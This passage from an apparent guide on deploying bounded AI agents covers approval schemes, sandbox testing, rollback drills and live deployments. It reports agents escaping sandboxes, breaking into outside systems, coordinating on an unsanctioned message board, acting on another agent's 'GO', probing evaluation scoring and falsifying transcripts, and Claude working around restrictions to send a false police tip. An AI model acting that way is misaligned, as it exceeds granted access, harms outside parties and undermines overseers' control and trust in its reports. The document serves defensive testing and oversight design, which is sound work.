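A classifier also judges an action better when it can see the consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to run a database migration, a routine change to a database's structure. The agent's command makes the change but also deletes three tables. The deletion isn't visible in the command's text, and a classifier of the kind Claude Code uses allowed the command.

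The Caper system saves a restore point and runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment with no network access. It then gives a separate model a short list of the command's effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and secrets it read. In the example, the list showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper rolls back and tells the agent why.

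Caper was tested on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the program did hidden damage in one and was harmless in the other.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

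Without the observed effects, the model could reduce harm only by blocking most of the harmless tasks too. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. That test used other companies' models in place of Anthropic's, so it is better evidence about the two methods than about Claude Code as a product. The researchers designed the tasks around damage that is not apparent from the command's text, which favours Caper. Caper works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy.

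Because the invoice agent stages its work, an approver can already examine the actual payment lines before any money moves.

### An approval scheme for the invoice agent

The company can also lose money even when every step looks permitted. Suppose a fraudster emails the finance department, and an employee changes the bank account in a supplier's file. That night the agent prepares a payment to the new account. The payment matches a genuine order and goes to the account in the file, as the rule requires. A clerk who sees only "Pay €4,200 to the chair supplier" will probably approve it. To catch the fraud, the clerk has to know that the account was recently changed because of an email.

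This scheme assigns each decision to one approver.

| Decision | Approver | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents, post entries and add payment lines within the limits | Standing rule | Allow |
| Edit a supplier's file, contact the bank or email an address that is not in the file | Standing rule | Never |
| Keep a permitted payment line or email in the queue | Classifier | Pass or hold |
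| Release the payment batch | Clerk | Release, remove lines or refuse |
| Change a rule or a supplier's bank account | Finance manager, during the day | Approve or refuse |

It works as follows.

1. **No "ask" rules at night.** Nobody is there to answer, so the rules either allow an action or forbid it. The classifier holds anything doubtful until morning.
2. **A classifier that knows the rules.** This is the judge that already checks each block against the specification. If it finds no permission for an action, it holds the action, however small the amount.
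3. **A budget of 20 individual reviews.** At the false-alarm rate of the model judge described earlier, the classifier would wrongly hold about 12 of 200 good payments. That leaves eight reviews for payments to new suppliers, payments to recently changed accounts and the largest amounts. At two minutes each, the reviews take 40 minutes.
4. **A stop when the budget runs out.** If more than 20 payments need individual review, the batch stays unreleased until a second person can share the work. The clerk doesn't hurry through the rest, and a flood of odd invoices delays payments without getting any of them approved.
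5. **One decision on the whole batch.** After the individual reviews, the clerk sees the total, the number of suppliers, how both compare with an ordinary night, and every bank account that has changed in the past month. For the chair supplier, the screen would read, "This pays €4,200 to an account that changed on Tuesday after an emailed request." A link opens the email, and the clerk phones the supplier on a number from before the change.
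6. **Approval of an exact version.** As with the block check, the approval applies only to the digital fingerprint of the batch on the screen. Nobody may release a payment to an account that they changed themselves.

The company should also measure how well the clerk reviews payments, as Anthropic measured its testers. Each night the harness can add one false payment line to the individual reviews and remove it before the batch goes to the bank. After 30 nights, the company would have a rough miss rate. If the clerk approves ten of the 30 false lines, the company should reduce the number of reviews or improve the screen before it gives the agent more to do.

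## Finding out whether the environment is really closed

The planted payment lines test the clerk, but the company also has to test its limits and recovery procedures. All of them depend on a complete list of the environment's outside connections. If the list leaves out a shared folder, the agent could change something that no restore point covers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their agents could affect outside systems in ways staff had not expected.

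### The July incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to break into software set up for the purpose. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got past these restrictions, entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

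The agents' sandboxes were wrongly assumed to be cut off from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had tested them, but they shared an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection and previously unknown flaws.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs, so these figures are estimates.

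OpenAI missed several earlier signs. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the shared service rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild. An alert about unusual use of credentials finally led to the full investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access in the timeline.

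OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes further and added controls so that compromising one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now requires software that monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in evaluations that use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after learning what to look for, so the figure may be optimistic.

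### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

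Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that in most of the reported cases Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, on 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

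Claude was working on live websites in this test, so the failure did not come from wrongly assuming that it was isolated from the internet. The test seems to have depended on the model stopping before it did anything with consequences for other people.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Fortune's account does not separate the time Anthropic took to detect the tip from the time it took to report it.

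Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Trying every route out

The invoice company should start with the systems its agent may contact: the document store, the ledger, the payment queue, the email queue and the model's provider. It then has to find out what each of them can contact, because OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use. If the document store can email people a link to a file, for example, the agent may be able to send emails that bypass the email queue.

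Somebody then has to try each route before the agent's first night.

| Route | Test | What counts as a pass | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Contact a test server that the company owns but has not put on the permitted list | The connection fails | The firewall's log shows a refusal, and the test server's log is empty |
| Credentials | Use the agent's account to try the bank, the supplier files and a dummy backup; search its environment for other passwords | Every login or change fails, and the search finds nothing extra | Access logs from the bank, supplier files and backup system; the search results |
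| Shared storage | Save a marked file from the agent's account and look for it from other accounts | Only the accounts on the list can see it | The storage system's access log |
| Messages between agents | Put "payment approved" in a delivery note that the second agent reads | Nobody's permissions change and no payment follows | The harness's log and the list of used approvals |
| People who act on the output | Put a test phone number on an invoice that fits no order | The clerk calls the number in the supplier's file | The test number's call log is empty |

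The message test reflects a July incident in which, according to OpenAI, one agent hesitated because an action looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. An approval should count only if it comes from the system that records approvals.

An ordinary script should run the network, credential and storage tests from the agent's machine, under the agent's account. Asking the agent to try would be a weaker test, because the model might refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the boundary would have stopped it. Each attempt that should fail should be paired with one that should succeed, such as a permitted ledger query, because if both fail, the network may be down.

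Proof that the environment is closed has to come from logs that the agent cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale.

A description of the environment can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. A company using agents should therefore test the connection itself, and check that its list of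 logs is complete before relying on a search of them.

### Restoring against a clock

A backup is useful only if the company can restore it in time. Suppose the finance staff discover at 7 a.m. that the night's ledger entries are wrong, and the books close at 8. If it takes 10 minutes to reach the person with the backup account, 25 to restore the data and 15 to compare it with emails already sent and approvals already used, they finish with 10 minutes to spare. If the database doubles in size and the restore takes 50 minutes, they miss the deadline even though every step still works.

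Someone who did not write the instructions should run the drill on a copy of the systems. It passes if the ledger, payment queue, exceptions list and agent's context all return to the same restore point within the hour. To prove this, the company can compare digital fingerprints taken at the restore point and after the restore, and keep the start and finish times from the database log.

The company should also try restoring its oldest backup. If a fault could stay hidden for three weeks but the backups go back only one week, there may be no clean copy left.

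### Stopping the agent in mid-task

Each invoice takes about five tool calls, so the company can stop the agent during each call and again just after it, ten stops in all. It should run the full set twice, once with the harness's stop command and once by disabling the agent's account, because the harness itself could fail.

After each stop, somebody checks for open sessions, scheduled jobs and half-finished entries, and whether the second agent, which reads delivery notes, is still running. The stop passes if every invoice is either finished or on the list of remaining work, the batch is unreleased, and no new call reaches any system. The access logs of the ledger and the queue should show nothing further from either agent, and they are the evidence to use because a blank screen at the agent's end would prove very little. After the account-disabling test, the harness may need a separate account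 to remove an unfinished entry.

### Injecting faults

Timed-out payments need two tests. In the first, the bank receives the payment but its confirmation gets lost, so software that always retries may pay twice. In the second, the payment gets lost on the way to the bank, so software that never retries leaves the supplier unpaid. The company can't tell the two cases apart, because in both it receives no answer.

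The company can run both in the bank's test system, along with several other faults.

| Fault | What counts as a pass | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's confirmation gets lost | The software looks up the payment reference and does not send again | One payment in the bank's test system |
| The payment never reaches the bank | The software looks up the reference, finds nothing and sends again with the same reference | One payment in the bank's test system |
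| The order database stops answering at 2 a.m. | The agent makes a safe stop | An unreleased batch and a list of the remaining invoices |
| The log becomes unreachable | The harness refuses the next call | No ledger entry later than the last line of the log |
| An invoice fits no order, however long the agent searches | It goes on the exceptions list with a reason | The list, and a harness log with no refused calls |

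The last fault is worth testing, even though it may look ordinary. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they put in more effort. The invoice agent has an accepted way to give up, and this test shows whether the agent uses it.

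### Timing the alarm

The company should also set off a false alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the staff. To find where the delay is, it needs to record when the fault began, when the alert went out, when a person answered, and when the agent lost access. If the alert takes a minute but nobody answers for an hour, better detection software would save at most a minute.

Suppose 45 minutes pass between the first and last of these times. The company assumed 30 minutes when it estimated the worst loss from an agent that could pay directly, so that estimate would rise from €100,000 to €150,000. The slowest drill is a better basis for the estimate than the average.

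The alarm must reach somebody who can stop the agent without asking anyone else. At OpenAI, people saw the signs in May, but the warning did not reach those who led the response in July. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The invoice company can be stricter because it loses little when a run stops. The harness can stop the agent as soon as the alert goes out, and a person can decide later whether to restart it. The drill passes if the agent loses access within the time the company assumed in its loss estimate, and the ledger's access log records when that happened.

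### When to repeat the tests

The company should repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the model, a tool, a credential or a permitted address. A stronger model may find a way out that the previous one missed. Connected systems change even when nobody changes the agent, so the company should also run all the tests on a schedule, perhaps every three months.

After a repair, the environment needs a new test before work resumes. In July, OpenAI blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but agents soon found other ways through that a test of the old route alone would have missed.

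### Warning signs

Between tests, the company can watch for four signs.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts after a refusal | A mistyped value or a rule that is too strict | End the run after three refusals and compare the attempts |
| Use of an unlisted credential | A setting left over from an earlier job | Disable the credential and find out how the agent got it |
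| Unexplained outside traffic | A software update that contacts a new address | Block the address and stop the agent |
| Unplanned contact between agents | Two agents writing to the same status file | Stop both and copy the messages |

Refused calls happen in ordinary work, so the company has to look at how the attempts differ. Retrying a call with a corrected date is usually harmless, but trying one tool after another to make a refused payment is not.

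The other three signs should never occur in a closed environment, so a single case is enough reason to stop the run. An alarm for every new address would be useless on an ordinary office computer, where programs contact new addresses all day.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The invoice company can do much of this with fixed rules because it knows which addresses and accounts the agent needs.

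Staff should save the evidence before they clean up. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service, it also erased the agents' message board before the repair team understood what the board meant.

### How much this tells us about routine work

The July incident is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will misbehave, because its agents were told to break into software, ran with reduced safeguards and often faced impossible tasks. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. That is encouraging for ordinary products, but the evaluation used hacking tasks and didn't measure wrong payments. A company that writes its own harness also can't assume it will get the same reduction.

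The October cases are closer to office work. Filling in a web form takes no hacking skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model, and Anthropic saw some of the unintended actions in its own internal use. Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program's code. An agent with access to a company's ledger could also alter records. The case studies came from simulations designed to find such failures, so the company can use them to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how often the failures will occur.

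The human mistakes carry over most directly to other settings. Somebody left a connection open, a search skipped some of the logs, and an early warning did not reach the people in charge. Any company could make these mistakes with a much weaker agent, although an agent that cannot run scripts would have fewer ways to exploit them.

A company's own experience may be too short to reveal rare failures. An agent that caused an incident on one night in 20 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 nights without one. Rarer failures could stay hidden for years at a single company, but they are more likely to appear in large evaluations such as OpenAI's July experiments, which METR reports involved tens of thousands of agents. The company can use incidents from such evaluations to choose its tests, but it has to run those tests on its own systems with the model it plans to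 use.

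## How bounded agents have performed in working deployments

Tests can show that the limits work when tested, but not how an arrangement holds up over months of ordinary use. Google and the state of Utah have each published some evidence from longer use. Google let an AI system run the cooling in its data centres, and Utah let the company Doctronic use one to renew prescriptions. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud software, has only benchmark results, but it is a useful comparison because it can undo its own repairs.

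| | Google's cooling control | STRATUS | Utah's prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was closed | Known equipment, with thousands of sensors | Benchmark versions of cloud services | A fixed list of drugs that somebody had already prescribed |
| Hard limits | Operators' constraints, which a local control system enforces again | Checks on the form of commands | A block on controlled drugs |
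| Where the checks sat | Before every action | After a repair | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal in phase one, afterwards in later phases |
| Recovery | Switch to conventional rules, or an operator takes over | A separate agent undoes the repair | A doctor takes over the case, but nobody can undo a dose |
| Main result | Cooling about 30% more efficient | At least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
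| Setting | Live, 2017–18 | Benchmarks, 2025 | Live, 2026, with a doctor approving every renewal |
| Who measured it | Google | The system's developers | Doctronic's doctors |

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google built a system that recommended settings for its cooling equipment, which operators then applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some new practices from the system but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the next version change the settings itself. The invoice company had a similar reason for not asking a clerk to approve a thousand tool calls a night.

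Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot of the sensor readings, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and chose from the rest those predicted to use the least energy while meeting constraints the operators had written. It sent these from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them.

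Operators could take over at any time, and conventional on-site rules would then run the cooling. If the AI broke a constraint, the controls switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state so that the equipment did not change abruptly.

Over nine months, the efficiency gain from Google's AI cooling system grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google gave up some possible savings by restricting the system to a narrow operating range. It still surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, described how it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The constraints applied to whatever settings the system chose, so nobody had to foresee that tactic.

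These are Google's own figures, and they compare the system with the plant's past performance, so part of the gain may have come from other changes. They also measure energy rather than safety. Gamble and Gao write that the system operated safely, but they do not report how often the local controls blocked an action, the AI broke a constraint or an operator took over. The networks did not read text written by outsiders, so they were not exposed to prompt injection. This deployment is better evidence that the limits work than that a language model would be reliable.

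### When a simple controller can take over

Google's backup rules resemble the simplex architecture, a control engineering design that pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs well, but nobody can prove it safe. Engineers have proved the simple controller safe under stated conditions. The complex controller runs until a monitor detects that the controlled system is nearing a safety boundary, and then the simple controller takes over. The complex controller may therefore contain serious faults without endangering the system, provided that the monitor and the simple controller work.

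The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. Let T be the current temperature, r the fastest it can rise, Δ the time until the monitor's next reading, and *o* the further rise before the simple controller brings the temperature down. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

T + rΔ + *o* < T_max.

Suppose the limit is 32 °C, the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C a minute and *o* is 2 °C. A monitor that takes a reading every minute must switch at 29.5 °C. If it takes a reading every five minutes, it must switch at 27.5 °C, which leaves the AI less room to save energy.

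A cooling plant suits this design because sensors measure the temperature, the temperature takes time to rise, and conventional rules can already run the equipment. Gamble and Gao describe Google's automatic switch as a response to a broken constraint, whereas the textbook design switches when a constraint is about to be broken. The switch therefore protects the servers only if the constraints leave a margin below the dangerous temperature.

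The invoice agent has no equivalent of the thermometer, because nothing measurable rises as it gets closer to paying a fraudster. A payment of €4,200 to the chair supplier's real account looks much like one to an account that a fraudster supplied, and a single payment does the harm before a monitor gets any warning. The nightly cap does limit something the company can measure, the total prepared for payment, but a batch well below the cap can still consist entirely of wrong payments.

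The company also lacks a simple controller for the agent's 30 invoices, which are the ones a script cannot handle. This is tolerable because the harness can stop and the payments can wait until morning. Cooling in a data centre cannot stop, because the servers keep producing heat, and a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets cannot wait either. Anyone delegating that kind of work needs a person or a program that can take over when the agent stops.

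### STRATUS and repairs that can be undone

Cloud repair falls between cooling and invoices, because software can measure whether a service is failing but not always why. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate language-model agents detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and, if necessary, undo it. After an attempted repair, the system checks whether the alerts have cleared, the cloud service is healthy and its normal workloads run.

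They call the safety rule transactional no-regression. If *m* measures how serious the failure is, STRATUS may keep a repair only if

*m* after the repair ≤ *m* before it.

Suppose an agent restarts a slow service with the wrong setting, and a second service then fails. STRATUS undoes the restart because it made the failure worse. The operators are back to one slow service, and STRATUS can try something else.

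A simplex monitor is designed to keep the plant from crossing the boundary, whereas STRATUS can cross it and then undo the change. That is acceptable only if the undo works and users can tolerate the damage in the meantime. The rule does not guarantee a repair, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it by never making matters worse. If *m* counted only alerts, an agent could also satisfy the rule by switching the alerts off.

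Chen, Pan and colleagues report that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two cloud-repair benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and that this advantage held across several models. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent and one from 60 to 90 per cent are both 1.5-fold increases, so the ratio alone is little help in judging whether a company could leave STRATUS unattended. The system's developers also ran the tests themselves, on benchmarks rather than during outages at a working company.

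*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a stricter design for cloud recovery, in which the agent can express only seven kinds of action. A small trusted program checks each proposed repair for scope, type and conflicts before anything runs. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the broken constraint to the agent, which gets up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan. The safety of this design doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but a person would have to handle any fault that needs an action outside those seven kinds.

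A small test on computer networks also suggests that limits outside the agent provide most of the protection. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) gave agents different interfaces for configuring shared routers, from low-level commands to ready-made operations. Agents were more reliable with the higher-level interface, but they damaged other customers' networks at the same rate whichever interface they used. Agents that got stuck abandoned the task, and the routers kept each customer's traffic separate whatever the agent did. The test had only 20 runs per interface on its main task and four with injected faults, so it could easily have missed a rare failure.

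### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's system began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026, under an agreement in which the state waived certain licensing rules for 12 months. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. It allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new one or change a dose. The drug must be on a published list, which excludes controlled substances. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs.

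A renewal goes through these steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
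5. It recommends renewal or sends the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Step 3 is a good example of a check against a source other than the patient or the AI, but much of step 4 depends on patients knowing and reporting the right facts.

The state reports hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. Anyone judging a similar pilot should ask which of the other limits the software enforces and which are only promises.

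The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The move to phase two matters most, because after that a doctor may not find a mistake until the patient has already taken the drug. In phase three, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the monthly sample will not include any particular bad renewal. Sampling can still reveal a frequent error, but it is a weak defence against a rare and serious one. The first 250 reviews would probably not include such an error either. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none of the 250 was.

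#### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescription refill pilot with Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report percentages but not the number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows.

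| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Sent the case to a doctor (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. Including those that the second doctor approved raises the figure to 97 per cent. The second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could not have lowered the figure. It would have been fairer if the second doctor had also reviewed some renewals that the first had approved.

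The doctors based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had missed a new illness, the reviewing doctor might have missed it too. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give the review a second source of information. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists stronger health-record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

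The slides also report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging for routine cases, but agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was right, and the doctors may become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did. Doctronic could measure this by planting faulty renewals, like the invoice company's false payment lines.

Before the launch, Doctronic had cited a much higher figure from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, although the diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Pavelle and his co-founder were among the study's authors. The 99.2 per cent figure was a poor forecast of the 91 per cent, though the two are not directly comparable because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from renewing a drug.

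About three months into Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it has since started an independent evaluation of the pilot.

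All these results come from phase one. Seven months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot had produced no evidence about what happens when the AI sends prescriptions by itself.

#### What the state narrowed and what it widened

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment because patients can otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

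The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor checked every decision. This answers the board's objection for phase one, but the objection applies more strongly to the later phases. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

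The state tightened the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It removed flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, from the pilot's drug list. To leave phase one, the AI now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 reviews, mostly of blood pressure drugs, could have let it renew antidepressants without prior review.

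The invoice company could adopt the same rule. Two hundred correct invoices for office supplies give little evidence of how the agent handles credit notes or foreign currency, so the company should reduce checking for each type based on the agent's record with that type.

A change to the system should also restart the count. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after doctors called some referrals too cautious. That might spare doctors many of the 87 unnecessary referrals in every 1,000 requests, but the earlier reviews would then be of a system no longer in use. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford similarly warned that suppliers may make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it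 first received.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10 per cent of cases, although the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The 10 per cent figure may be a reporting error.

The state added other pilots to the programme while narrowing this one. A second agreement, with Legion Health, covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs that are not controlled, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes it as narrower and more specialised than Doctronic's. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more pilots in October, one of which lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The state restricts that pilot to mild cases and approved creams or gels, but starting a treatment requires a diagnosis, which renewing one usually does not, so Doctronic's results are weak support for it.

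### Deployments that leave no record

None of these three systems was withdrawn, which probably reflects what gets published more than how often such systems fail. Google and Doctronic both had a commercial reason to report success, and a company that quietly switches off a disappointing agent has little reason to publish its error rate. Utah is unusual in publishing its agreements and some of the results, so outsiders can know about the removed drugs and the dispute with the board.

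Evidence from ordinary business use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, found that most of the evidence for the recommended ways of making agents reliable, including rollback, came from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agents in production use outside cloud operations.

A company judging a supplier's agent should ask for the figures that success stories leave out: how many actions the limits blocked, how often a person took over, how many commits had to be reversed, and which customers stopped using the agent. A supplier that has run an agent for a year should have this information in its logs. If it can't produce it, it probably hasn't been measuring the agent's failures.
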